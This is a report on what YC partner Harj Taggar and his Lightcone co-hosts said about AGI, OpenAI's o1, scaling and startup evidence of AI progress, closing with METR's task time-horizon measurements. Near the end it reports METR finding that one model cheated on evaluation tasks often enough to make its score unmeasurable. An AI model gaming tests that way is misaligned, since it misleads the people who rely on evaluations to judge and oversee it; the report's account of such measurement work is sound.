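# Harj Taggar on the pace of AI progress and AGI: what he has said on the Lightcone podcast

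## Who is Harj Taggar, and what is the Lightcone podcast?

Harj Taggar is a managing partner at Y Combinator (YC), a San Francisco firm that funds and advises early-stage startups, and one of the four regular hosts of its podcast *Lightcone*. Since 2024 the hosts have discussed what new AI models can do, whether the methods behind them will keep working and, occasionally, how far off human-level AI might be. Taggar has spent his career founding, investing in and advising startups rather than doing AI research.

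### Career

Taggar studied law at Oxford and graduated in 2006, according to *Harj Taggar*, his biography on Y Combinator's website. But in June 2026 he said on TBPN, a live technology talk show, that he had started in law school, dropped out and taught himself to program. Both accounts can be true if he went to law school after finishing his degree.

His first company, Auctomatic, made auction-management software for small businesses. Y Combinator lists three founders: Taggar, Kulveer Taggar and Patrick Collison, who later co-founded the payments company Stripe. YC funded Auctomatic in the winter of 2007, and Live Current Media bought it the next year. Paul Buchheit, the lead developer of Gmail, invested in Auctomatic and later became Taggar's colleague and, much later, the first guest on *Lightcone*.

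YC hired Taggar in February 2010. In *Welcome Harj*, Ohanian (2010) wrote that Taggar would officially be in charge of business development but would also do "pretty much everything we do", including choosing and advising startups. That November, YC made him and Buchheit partners, the first it had added since opening in 2005 (SiliconANGLE, *Y Combinator Brings In New Partners*, 2010). Part of his job was to help YC grow beyond 25 companies at a time.

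He left in 2014 to start Triplebyte, which sold employers a test of software engineers' skills, but he kept his ties to YC. In *Welcome Kevin, Michael, Steve, Dalton, and Andrew*, Graham listed him as a part-time partner, along with Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI. YC funded Triplebyte in the summer of 2015 and gave Taggar a seat on its Board of Overseers while he ran the company. Apple and American Express used the test, and Triplebyte raised more than $50 million over three rounds, according to Ralston (2020) in *Welcome Aaron and Harj*. Taggar moved to an advisory role at Triplebyte at the end of 2019, and Ralston's post announced his return to YC in April 2020.

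Karat (2023), an interviewing company, bought Triplebyte's test and the team behind it, and Triplebyte's recruiting business closed the same month, so the description "acquired by Karat" in YC's list of partners is slightly generous. The test adjusted its questions to each candidate's level as they went along. So Taggar had spent years working on how to measure whether someone can do a job before he began to hear founders ask the same question about AI.

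By YC's count, he has advised more than 1,000 companies over 17 batches. Five of them have gone public, and more than 20, including Coinbase and Instacart, have reached valuations of a billion dollars.

### What a YC partner sees

A batch is a group of startups that YC funds and advises together for about three months. YC used to run two a year, but it held its first fall batch in 2024 and now starts one every season. Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC* explains that each company gets $500,000. Of that, $125,000 buys YC 7% of the company, and the other $375,000 turns into shares later, on terms that match the best the company gives other investors in the meantime. The three months end with Demo Day, when the founders pitch to investors. A founder told TBPN that there were about 200 companies at the June 2026 Demo Day.

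Partners do most of the work in office hours, YC's name for advice sessions. They hold them with small groups of founders every two weeks, and one-on-one as often as founders ask. Diana Hu, one of Taggar's co-hosts, logged more than 2,100 office hours with nearly 230 companies over four years, or about ten a week (Tan, 2026, *Diana Hu Is YC's Newest Managing Partner*).

This is where Taggar's evidence comes from. He hears from dozens of small teams trying the same new models on different jobs in the same month, often before their products are public. He learns what they built, what they gave up on, what customers paid for, and how much the computing cost. When TBPN's hosts asked him in June 2026 whether founders were burning through their money on AI usage, he drew on the batch he had just advised and said they weren't yet, because they found the AI companies' subscription plans generous.

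The same position also biases what he sees. YC's partners choose the companies, so the founders he sees are ambitious, already believe in what they're building, and mostly want to build with AI. He sees each company most closely for three months, which is enough time for it to sign a customer but not to find out whether the customer stays. YC also owns a stake in every company. His reports can still be accurate, but a strong batch is better evidence of what good founders can get out of a model than of how the model performs for everybody else.

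### The podcast

*Lightcone* first appeared in podcast feeds on 29 April 2024 with an episode on building AI startups, and five more episodes followed the next day. Taggar's co-hosts are Garry Tan, YC's president and chief executive; Jared Friedman, who co-founded the document-sharing site Scribd; and Diana Hu, who co-founded Escher Reality, an augmented-reality company. Y Combinator's *YC General Partners* emphasizes that every partner once founded a company with YC's money. Hu is the host with formal training in machine learning, which she studied at Carnegie Mellon.

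Episodes typically run 30 to 50 minutes, and a new one has come out about every two weeks. At first the four hosts talked only to each other. Buchheit came on the show in August 2024, and since then the podcast has alternated between conversations among the hosts and interviews, mostly with founders and occasionally with someone from an AI lab.

YC's tagline for the show is "Techno optimism for technical founders". Founders choosing what to build want to know what models will be able to do in a year or so, what they will cost, and whether OpenAI is about to release the same product for free. A date for human-level AI is not much use to them. The descriptions in Y Combinator's *Lightcone Podcast* reflect these priorities. The one for June 2024 opens with news about the largest models and goes straight to how founders can avoid "being steamrolled by the competition". The one for 14 November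 2024 mentions the debate over whether AI progress is about to hit a wall, then moves on within a sentence, without settling it, to what founders built at a hackathon.

The show has a business reason to be optimistic, because YC does better when more people start companies. Some of the episode descriptions end with an invitation to apply. Y Combinator's *Lightcone Podcast* (2024) has a May 2024 episode titled "Why This Is The Perfect Time To Start A Startup", and a January 2025 episode is titled "AI Revolution: Why This Is The Best Time To Start A Startup". Both titles may have been right, but it's hard to imagine the show running the opposite one, so a listener should discount its enthusiasm a little.

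### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best human ability. The hosts use "AGI" loosely and share no definition of it, and Y Combinator (YC) uses "superintelligence" even more loosely in its titles. For example, *How To Build Superintelligence Inside Your Company* (2026) is about the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that YC set up for its own staff.

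Scaling means improving models by training them with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data and more computing power. Researchers found that a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as these grow, and they call the formulas for that curve scaling laws. Each further cut of, say, 10% in the error multiplies the computing power needed by the same factor each time, so the amount needed rises steeply. This led to worry in 2024 that further scaling would stop being worth the money.

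A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in preview in September 2024. Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, rather than during training.

If a shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises it by 20%, is the price back where it began? A small model that answers at once may well say yes, because yes sounds right. One remedy is to train a bigger model on more text, so that its first guess is better. The other is to let the small model write out the steps: 100 becomes 80, 20% of 80 is 16, and 80 plus 16 is 96, so the price is 4% lower than at the start. The bigger model uses most of its extra computing power during training, though each answer also takes somewhat more, while writing out the steps takes extra computing power for every question.

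AI companies do both reasoning and scaling. A reasoning model also needs its own training before the extra steps help much, so the two aren't entirely separate choices.

### The episodes that matter here

YC has published several dozen episodes, and many have little to do with AI progress, including some on co-founder disputes, rockets, and where to live in San Francisco. The table lists the most relevant ones, with dates from YC's podcast feeds. *Lightcone* had its own feed until early December 2025, and later episodes came out on Y Combinator's broader startup podcast.

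| Date | Episode | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | Better AI Models, Better Startups | New models and the companies that build on them |
| 27 June 2024 | 10 People + AI = Billion Dollar Company? | AI and the size of companies |
| 9 August 2024 | Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom | AGI and the early days of OpenAI |
| 22 August 2024 | Are We In An AI Hype Cycle? | Comparisons with earlier booms |
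| 1 November 2024 | The 10 Trillion Parameter AI Model With 300 IQ | Much larger models |
| 14 November 2024 | Why The Next AI Breakthroughs Will Be In Reasoning, Not Scaling | o1 and a hackathon at YC |
| 22 November 2024 | Vertical AI Agents Could Be 10X Bigger Than SaaS | AI products that do a whole job in one industry |
| 13 December 2024 | 2024's Biggest Startup Trends | Review of the year |
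| 1 January 2025 | The Lightcone 2025 Forecast | Predictions for the year |
| 5 March 2025 | Vibe Coding Is The Future | Programming by describing what you want |
| 30 May 2025 | State-Of-The-Art Prompting For AI Agents | Getting reliable work out of models |
| 22 December 2025 | What Surprised Us Most In 2025 | Review of the year |
| 27 February 2026 | The Fastest Path To Super Intelligence | Interview with Ian Fischer of the startup Poetiq |
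| 27 March 2026 | How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI | Interview with the creator of the ARC tests of machine intelligence |
| 27 May 2026 | How To Build Superintelligence Inside Your Company | YC's internal AI agents |
| 18 September 2026 | The State of Startups in 2026 | Trends among YC's companies |
| 16 November 2026 | The Rise Of AI Coworkers | Interview with two builders of the AI agent Grok Bot |

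### Who said what

The podcast is an unscripted conversation among four colleagues, one of whom runs the firm. They agree readily, finish each other's points and change the subject when something more interesting comes up. A host who doesn't challenge a bold remark doesn't necessarily agree with it. The hosts seldom define their terms, and they make few forecasts that can be checked later. Only one episode in the table, a seven-minute one, sets out to make predictions.

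It is also often hard to tell who is talking. YC's descriptions of the 2024 episodes refer only to "the hosts", and YC began listing their first names in May 2025. Most transcripts in circulation don't name the speakers, and the software that makes them turns "Harj" into "Harge", "Harsh" or "Arch". Some transcripts number the speakers, but the numbers are only partly reliable. In the transcript of Taggar's December 2025 appearance on TBPN, where he is "Harsh Tigar", the software split his side of one conversation among four speaker numbers, sometimes mid-sentence.

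A remark counts as Taggar's in this report only if the video or a transcript with speaker names confirms it, another host addresses him by name, or the speaker mentions his own company, since Taggar is the only one of the four hosts who founded Triplebyte. Any other remark is attributed to "one of the hosts". Some of Taggar's remarks will therefore go uncredited, but that is a smaller mistake than crediting him with a colleague's forecast.

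## What did Taggar say in 2024 about AGI, o1 and scaling?

In the 2024 remarks attributed to him, Taggar gave no date for AGI. He asked a guest whether it was coming, and he thought aloud about what OpenAI's o1 would mean for people starting companies. The bolder claims in those conversations, about o1 as a step towards AGI and about AI designing better chips for itself, came from his co-hosts or from a host whom the transcripts don't name.

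### Taggar's questions to Paul Buchheit

The Lightcone hosts discussed AGI in the episode *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom*, released on 9 August 2024. Speaker 0 in the transcript is almost certainly Taggar, because a colleague follows up Speaker 0's question about Meta with the words "to build on Harj's question". The questions below are labelled Speaker 0, and one of them appears only in the clip that opens the show.

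Taggar spent most of the interview asking about Google and Meta. He then said that the hosts, busy helping startups, hadn't talked about where AI was heading. He asked whether it was trending towards AGI and, if so, whether there would still be startups, money or humans.

Buchheit said that nobody really knows, but he thought AI was on the path to AGI. For decades, he argued, AI research had used up money and returned little, but now investment was producing useful results, which attracted more investment and improved the AI further. He compared this to two warm spheres of plutonium that explode when brought together. His argument explains why investment would continue, but it doesn't show that investment is enough to reach AGI.

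Taggar pressed Buchheit on why, if the path was so clear, not all smart people agreed. He named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argues that language models won't lead to AGI because a system learns too little about the physical world from predicting text. Buchheit said that was a question for LeCun. Earlier in the interview, though, he had partly answered it by saying that a model has to build some picture of reality to predict the next word well, even if text limits that picture. He also conceded that some pieces of AGI were still missing, and he expected researchers to add them one at a time.

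Hu (Speaker 4, by elimination) suggested that one of those pieces was slow, deliberate thinking. Models were bad at it but good at fast, intuitive thinking, and she thought closing that gap would be a step towards AGI. Someone, probably Buchheit, added that ChatGPT was just running on stream of consciousness, and that an obvious next step was to give it time to think. OpenAI released o1-preview five weeks later.

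Buchheit predicted that by 2033 an AI could watch someone who works through a laptop and a webcam, learn their job and impersonate them on a video call.

Taggar also asked what tips neutral people towards doom or optimism about AI. Buchheit mostly talked about people who had already made up their minds. He said some are doomers by nature, and recalled the famines that *The Population Bomb* had predicted for the 1970s and 1980s. In his view, doomers always want central control. That may be a reason to distrust their forecasts, but it doesn't tell a neutral person whether AI is dangerous. Buchheit also had his own catastrophe in mind, in which a government or a few companies use AI to lock everyone else down for good.

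Taggar then partly answered his own question, saying that YC and other startups had "a huge role to play" because the optimistic vision becomes more inspiring as people see more good AI tools. This is the clearest opinion he gives in the interview about AI's future, and it concerns public attitudes. He asks whether AGI is coming but doesn't give his own view.

### The case that o1 was a step towards AGI

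In the Lightcone episode *Why The Next AI Breakthroughs Will Be In Reasoning, Not Scaling*, from 14 November 2024, one of the hosts says that people discussing AGI a year earlier were already thinking about an approach like o1's, and wondering what would happen once developers could teach models to think better rather than just to produce correct answers.

The host thought o1 made this possible because a developer could now give feedback on every step. Suppose a model working on the shop's price gets from 100 to 80 correctly and then adds 20 instead of 16. Feedback on each step would show where the mistake is, while feedback on the answer alone would show only that 100 is wrong.

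The discussion then turned to inference-time compute, which let o1 users get a better answer by spending more money and time on a question.

The argument was that AI will at some point design chips better than people can, and so remove one of the limits on its own intelligence. The host had read that o1 was good at chip design and concluded that "we're on the pathway".

It isn't clear who said this. The remarks about chips and feedback both refer to conversations a year earlier, so the same person probably made both, and it could have been Taggar. But the speaker also mentions what the founders of Camfer, a startup Taggar worked with, had been telling "you", which sounds more like someone else talking to Taggar.

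The point about computing power was the best supported. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved both with more training by trial and reward and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Further gains took far more computing. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised o1's score to 83%, and using a separately trained scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

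The point about feedback was weaker. OpenAI hadn't said that it rewarded individual steps, and it hid o1's raw reasoning from users, so a startup couldn't correct it step by step. Later in the episode, the hosts wished they could see and edit the steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as o1. DeepSeek had trained it largely by rewarding correct final answers, and reported that its attempts to score individual steps hadn't worked well. Teaching a model to reason was as important as the host thought, but it didn't require scoring every step.

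### Can AI design better chips for itself?

The hosts don't name the paper about o1 and chips, but it was probably *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of mostly academic researchers outside OpenAI. It reports "impressive performance in chip design tasks". Those tasks were answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for design software, and summarizing and analyzing bugs. They are useful at a chip company, but they don't include designing a processor.

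The demonstration on the show was even further off, although one host introduced it as "doing exactly that". The startup Diode had used o1 to choose the parts for a wearable heart-rate monitor and connect them on a circuit board, which joins finished chips that other people designed. To loosen the limit on AI, a system has to improve the processors themselves, and do it better than some of the best engineers in the world.

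Two days after the episode came out, a blogger made a similar objection to YC's call for startups that use language models to design chips. In zach.be's *YC is wrong about LLMs for chip design* (2024), he granted that the models could write working Verilog, the code engineers use to describe circuits. But he didn't think they could invent the new architectures that produce big gains in performance. He compared the idea to high-level synthesis, an earlier attempt to make chip design cheap, which had produced disappointing chips. He thought cheaper design could still help in niche markets.

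A different kind of AI was already helping to design chips. Google's AlphaChip learns by trial and reward how to arrange the blocks of a chip, and it had contributed to chips that were sent for manufacture, according to the survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025). The survey also found that no agent built on a language model had yet taken an industrial chip to that stage without human help.

Progress in 2026 was quick. In May, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that Verkor's AI agent had designed an accelerator, a chip for running language models, in 80 hours, which is very close to what the host had imagined. An earlier version had designed a general-purpose processor, though some people in the industry pointed out that the underlying models might have seen similar open designs in training. Two months later, *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) still judged such agents too unreliable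 for industrial use, partly because they lose track of what a design is supposed to do as it moves between stages.

Ricursive Intelligence, a company whose founders worked on AlphaChip, is built on the host's argument. It wants AI to design better chips that in turn speed up AI, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. The host was right about the direction but had poor evidence for it in 2024. Even an AI that was excellent at designing chips would need factories to make them and electricity to run them.

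### Reasoning beside scaling

In the November episode, a host speaking to Tan also argued that reasoning gave AI a second way to improve. The host said people were so focused on GPT-5, the next larger model, that they were underrating o1. Researchers were both making the underlying model bigger and training it, by trial and reward, to get better at doing things. The host called the second approach "totally orthogonal" to the first, meaning that it could advance even if scaling slowed down.

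The episode's title goes further than the hosts did, since none of them said scaling was finished. Tan said Altman now wanted to scale up 10,000 times, at a cost of about a trillion dollars.

Scaling had also been the main subject of Lightcone's *The 10 Trillion Parameter AI Model With 300 IQ*, released on 1 November. One host put the best models at roughly 500 billion parameters and said that 10 trillion would be two orders of magnitude more, so people might expect another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But 10 trillion is only 20 times 500 billion, while by the host's own figures GPT-3 was about 100 times the size of GPT-2. The host's reasoning therefore implies a smaller leap, unless the model had 50 trillion parameters.

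Good evidence supported the second direction. OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling o1's method "differ substantially" from those on ordinary training, and its researchers made a similar point on Sequoia Capital's podcast. But OpenAI's charts plot accuracy against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so reasoning has diminishing returns, as scaling does.

The hosts also expected the full o1 to be a "huge step function" above the preview that founders were using. OpenAI's figures support this for competition mathematics, where the score rose from 45% to 74%, but on hard science questions it rose only from 73% to 77%.

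How OpenAI had trained o1 was mostly guesswork, and Hu and her colleagues presented much of it that way.

| What the hosts guessed | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|
| The method grew out of OpenAI's Dota-playing system and drew on DeepMind's AlphaGo (Hu) | It used large-scale reinforcement learning; the announcement mentions neither system |
| The training used many problems with known answers, perhaps in mathematics and science, and rewarded correct output (Hu and a colleague) | Nothing about the training problems, though o1 scored well in both subjects |
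| OpenAI paid for a large new dataset of tasks broken into steps (one of the hosts) | Nothing about such a dataset; it called the training "highly data-efficient" |
| OpenAI hid the reasoning to protect its lead (one of the hosts) | Competitive advantage was one reason; the others were user experience and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring |

Georgetown University's CSET, a technology-policy research center, reported that many outside observers suspected OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. Of the guesses on the podcast, the one about problems with known answers looks best in hindsight, because DeepSeek largely trained R1 that way.

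The host who thought people were underrating o1 was soon proved right. The podcaster Rob Wiblin later recalled that in early 2025, o1 and its successor o3 led many people in AI to expect AGI much sooner, although the mood reversed later that year. The contrast between reasoning and scaling has held up less well, because the leading labs still pursue both as of late 2026.

### Taggar's two scenarios for founders

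Taggar himself talked about what o1 would do to startups, setting out two possibilities in the 1 November episode. The transcript doesn't label them as his, but the person replying begins by offering "an even more bullish version" and addresses him by name.

In his first scenario, o1 is so powerful that OpenAI captures all the value of anything built on it. In the second, which he called more optimistic, o1 makes AI products reliable. Founders in the batch were spending much of their time getting prompts to work and checking the output. If the model did that for them, they could concentrate on design, sales and customer relationships, as other software founders do. Newcomers might even have an advantage, because what older startups had learned about prompting would be "temporary knowledge".

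Friedman apparently gave the more optimistic version. He said that AI couldn't be used at all for some jobs because a mistake would be too serious, and that more accurate models would change this. In his scenario, companies can sell products that nobody could sell before, whereas in Taggar's second scenario existing products become easier to build.

The hosts saw a problem with the optimistic view. If every founder gets a reliable model on the first day, starting a competing company becomes much easier. One of them also argued against the first scenario by comparing OpenAI to Google, which could have built Airbnb but probably never would have, because that takes too much knowledge of a particular business.

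Two weeks later, on the 14 November episode, Taggar said it seemed unlikely that AI would make strong technical teams less important. A model might get everyone 80% or 90% of the way, he said, but some customers, such as people designing aircraft parts, would pay a lot for the rest. If so, the skill of making AI accurate isn't temporary, which seems to conflict with his second scenario. Both ideas can be true in different markets, since a hobbyist needs less precision than an aircraft engineer, but he didn't say which kind of market he expected to be larger.

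Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, later raised a problem for both scenarios. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argued that competition will push the price of AI agents down to the cost of the computing they use. Human lawyers are expensive because they are scarce, but AI lawyers won't be scarce. Much of the value would then go to customers rather than to OpenAI or the founders.

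### How long did OpenAI's lead last?

Taggar's first scenario depended on OpenAI staying ahead. On the same episode, one of the hosts asked whether o1 was a breakthrough that rivals couldn't copy, or whether Llama, Claude and Gemini would reach the same level within six months. The host said that OpenAI was usually first but had never kept a lead, and left the question open.

Six months was a good guess. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview, and let anyone download it and read its reasoning. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024 and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Of the three rivals the host named, only Meta's Llama had no reasoning model within six months. According to McGrew, every leading lab was focusing on reasoning in 2025.

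R1 matched o1, but OpenAI remained ahead because it had announced o3 in December 2024, before R1 came out. Still, other labs had reasoning models before OpenAI could take the whole market for products built on them, and in late 2026 OpenAI shares the lead with Anthropic and Google. Taggar's first scenario could still come true in another form if the big labs together sell the products that startups hoped to sell.

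### Other people's dates for AGI

At the start of the 14 November episode, Tan said that Altman had written an essay predicting AGI and superintelligence "within thousands of days", and had told him in person that it would take between four and fifteen years, which would mean between late 2028 and late 2039. Altman was more cautious in the essay, *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that superintelligence was possible in a few thousand days but might take longer.

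One of the hosts replied that Altman had sounded "kind of like a crazy person" when he talked about AGI in 2015, and had turned out to be right. Altman had certainly been right to take AI seriously, but his forecast still had years to run, and it wasn't confirmed just because more people now found it plausible.

On 1 November one of the hosts had gone further, saying "you could make a strong case that AGI is basically already here", because a software engineer could now automate most of what most office workers do, with 90 to 98% accuracy. But if an engineer has to build a separate program for each job, much of the generality comes from the engineer. Hu had made almost the same point in August, when she said that founders who hard-coded the steps of a job for their AI were using "a hack for now" and that this wasn't the ultimate path to AGI.

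## How does Taggar judge whether AI is improving?

Taggar has never set out a method on Lightcone, but when he talks about startups he keeps returning to whether a product that failed on the last model works on the new one, which models and tools founders choose when they could use any of them, and whether customers will pay for the result. Answering these questions doesn't require a definition of AGI, and founders can often answer the first within days of getting a new model.

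### The o1 hackathon

In the autumn of 2024, YC and OpenAI held a hackathon at YC's office and gave startups early access to o1. Hu ran it, OpenAI sent researchers and engineers, and Altman opened it and judged the winners. People usually build hackathon projects to throw away. But as one of the hosts pointed out on Lightcone's 14 November episode, these teams were all funded companies with real users, building features they planned to release.

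Diode, the circuit-board startup, provides the cleanest comparison. Its software could already draw much of a circuit with earlier models, but a person had to choose the components. During the batch, the company tried to get GPT-4o to choose them, and it "flat out didn't work". Diode then gave o1 essentially the same prompts and got a usable design. Since the company, task and prompts were essentially the same, the model is the most likely cause of the difference. But the hosts showed only one successful board and gave no success rate, and the presenter said the layout needed some adjusting by hand.

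Taggar introduced Camfer, an AI agent for computer-aided design, as "Devin for CAD", after the AI software engineer Devin. A user describes a part in words, and Camfer opens the design program SolidWorks and clicks through it as a person would. In the demonstration, the user asked for five airfoils for a speed of 50 miles per hour, with at least 15 times as much lift as drag at a given angle. o1 wrote out the equations, and Camfer ran several simulations at once. The hosts didn't compare this with an earlier model's attempt, so the demonstration is better evidence of what Camfer could do than of how much o1 helped.

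GigaML, which sells AI customer support, had the most dramatic numbers, but also the least certain. Before o1, its system combined a GPT model with hand-written rules and got about 70% of cases wrong. At the hackathon, the error rate fell to 5%. A speaker, probably Taggar, first said that GigaML had gone from solving basically none of the most complicated tickets to solving 15%. Someone then asked whether 15% was the error rate, and the hosts settled on 85% solved.

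The corrected figure is more plausible, but the numbers still don't fit together if they all describe the same set of tickets. If 15% of the hardest tickets fail and only 5% of all tickets do, the hardest ones can be at most a third of the total. The old system must then have failed on more than half of the easier tickets to have a 70% failure rate overall. Yet Taggar said on the same episode that even simple rules-based systems handled most easy cases fairly well. One of the speakers mentioned "the other row", so they were probably reading from a table that covered different kinds of ticket. GigaML reported a large improvement on its own tests, but the hosts didn't say how many tickets it tested or who marked the answers.

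GigaML had also changed two things at once. It had switched to o1 and put a lot of work into evals, the sets of test cases a company uses to measure how often its product gets a task right. Jake Heller, the founder of the legal AI company Casetext, had recommended this on an earlier episode. Another of the hosts' examples may have the same problem. On Lightcone's 1 November episode, they said the startup DryMerge had gone from 80% accuracy to about 99% just by replacing GPT-4o with o1. Two weeks later, one of them credited careful testing for the 100% accuracy of a company that the transcript calls "Dyer", which may well be DryMerge.

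One of the hosts said that o1 wasn't a big improvement for some teams building AI coding agents, because they had already made their own systems for taking a model through a problem step by step.

### Why a small gain can look like a sudden jump

Phone agents are the hosts' best example of a product that failed and then worked. In the two batches before summer 2024, several startups tried to build them, but the agents answered too slowly and got confused when people interrupted. By the summer, voice companies were among the fastest growing in the batch. Domu's agents called people about their debts, and HappyRobot's called truck drivers to ask where they were. One of the hosts said anyone who had looked at a voice app six months earlier would have thought it was years away from mattering.

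The models needn't have improved suddenly for this to happen. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to get ten steps right to complete a call, and its success at each step doesn't depend on the others. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes only 35% of calls, which makes it useless to most businesses. At 98% per step it completes 82%, and at 99.5% it completes 95%, which might make it a good product.

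Real steps aren't independent, since an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or misunderstand the first sentence and get everything after it wrong. But the example still shows that founders' reports are good evidence of when a model has become useful for a particular job, and poor evidence of how much it had to improve to get there. They also leave out progress that happens too early to matter to a customer. If the agent's success rate per step rose from 79% to 90%, it would complete 35% of its calls instead of 9%, and its founder would still say that it didn't work.

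### What founders choose to build with

On the 1 November episode, Taggar discussed figures that Friedman had collected from YC's startups. He said that a year earlier, everyone had built on ChatGPT. Between the winter and summer 2024 batches, the share of companies using Anthropic's Claude rose from 5% to 25%, and the share using Meta's Llama from 0% to 8%. About 15% of the summer batch was already using o1, which OpenAI hadn't fully released.

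The founders' own tools had changed too. Half of the summer batch wrote code with Cursor, a startup's AI code editor, and 12% used GitHub Copilot, which had Microsoft's funding and early access to OpenAI's models. A host said Cursor was five times as popular as Copilot in the batch, though the figures given on the show work out to about four times.

These choices are useful evidence because switching models is fairly easy, and a startup that picks a worse one out of loyalty or habit will probably lose customers. One of the hosts said that what a batch uses is a very good predictor of which products will succeed, and that Stripe and Amazon's cloud business had both wanted to win over YC's startups for that reason. The claim is plausible, but the hosts only named winners. Testing it would also require a list of products that were popular in a batch and then disappeared.

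A model's share of the batch also depends on its price and speed. Hu noted that founders weren't choosing the biggest models, because smaller ones that had learned from them were faster and cheaper to run. More importantly, shares measure how models compare with each other. If every model became twice as good, the shares might not change. Claude's rise shows that it had become a better choice for many startups, but not necessarily that AI as a whole was improving quickly.

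### Customers and the last 10%

Taggar also said that when GigaML tried to sell its AI customer support, companies told the founders it was overkill. The companies' existing systems handled the simple tickets, and they didn't believe AI could handle the complicated ones, which took up most of the time. Then Zepto, an Indian grocery-delivery company, signed up. One of the hosts said GigaML had told him that it automated 30,000 tickets a day, work that had occupied more than a thousand people.

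A contract is better evidence than a demonstration because the customer has its own reasons to check that the product works. But Zepto had only "just signed up" and was itself a YC company. An MIT study later found that most companies' AI projects had produced no measurable return.

Taggar believes strong technical teams will stay valuable because some customers, such as the aircraft designers he hoped Camfer could win, pay a lot for the final 10% of accuracy. In the ten-step illustration, going from 98% to 99.5% accuracy per step means removing three quarters of the remaining mistakes, which are probably the hardest ones. A team that can do this can offer something its competitors can't, even if they all use the same model.

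GigaML's history complicates the argument. Its founders first wanted to help Indian high-school students apply to American colleges. YC disliked the idea but funded them because they were brilliant engineers. They then sold fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialized examples. This let companies get results as good as OpenAI's from open models. But as models got better and cheaper, fewer customers needed the service. The founders switched the company to customer support, where they could still use what they had learned.

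Fine-tuning provided the last 10%, and the AI labs later provided much of that 10% to everybody. So the strongest teams benefit from this kind of work only if the next model won't do it for them. One of the hosts suggested that this might be the case for a startup that writes 10,000 test cases based on how a particular industry does its work, using information that isn't on the internet. A better model wouldn't automatically have that information, though it might need fewer corrections.

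### How far to trust the startups

The hackathon results were selected twice, first when YC chose the companies and again when the hosts talked about the teams with the best results. Most of the numbers came from the founders, who had reason to impress their investors. There was also no control group, such as GigaML's old model tested with the new evals, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from o1.

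YC also had close ties to OpenAI, whose model it was praising. Altman was running YC when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and one of the hosts said on the 14 November episode that OpenAI "basically spun out of YC". At the hackathon, OpenAI provided the model, some of the technical help and a judge. The event was a good way to help startups build things, but it wasn't designed to test whether o1 fell short of expectations.

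Comparing the same company before and after a new model answers much of this. Diode's founders were just as ambitious when they were using GPT-4o, and had every reason to make it work. YC's interest in good news can't easily explain why phone agents failed in two batches and succeeded in the next. Founders also get better at their jobs over time, so a comparison over six months is weaker evidence than one over a few days. But when several teams are stuck on the same problem and a new model solves it with the same prompts, the model has almost certainly improved at something useful.

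It's less clear that better models have made YC's companies more successful. Tan has said that the summer and fall 2024 batches each grew by an average of 10% a week, which would more than triple the starting figure in 12 weeks, but he didn't say what was growing. A rough analysis of valuations in 2025 suggested that newer companies were less successful. Of the 20 YC companies worth the most two years after their batch, only one, Tennr, had joined in 2023 or later, although such companies made up 16% of those with data. The average value after two years was $13.3 million for the newer companies and $46.1 million for the older ones, in 2025 dollars.

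That analysis relied on an AI model to look up the valuations, and it didn't adjust for higher interest rates or larger batches. It also came too early to show what the models of 2025 and 2026 did for startups. Still, it suggests that a product can suddenly start working without making its company unusually valuable, which isn't surprising if every competitor gets the same model. It doesn't show that AI was useless to founders.

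### METR's time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress more systematically. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to each agent's results to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work.

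METR gives every model the same tasks and counts the failures, which avoids the main problem with stories from a hackathon. But a 50% success rate isn't good enough for most of the startups Taggar advises, and the horizon gets much shorter when the required rate is higher. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. METR doesn't publish a figure for 99%, which would need many more tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones. Its results therefore can't show much about the last few percent of reliability that Taggar thinks customers will pay for.

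By mid-2026 the tasks were also becoming too easy. Only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours. METR (2026) then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these a reliable measurement.

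METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

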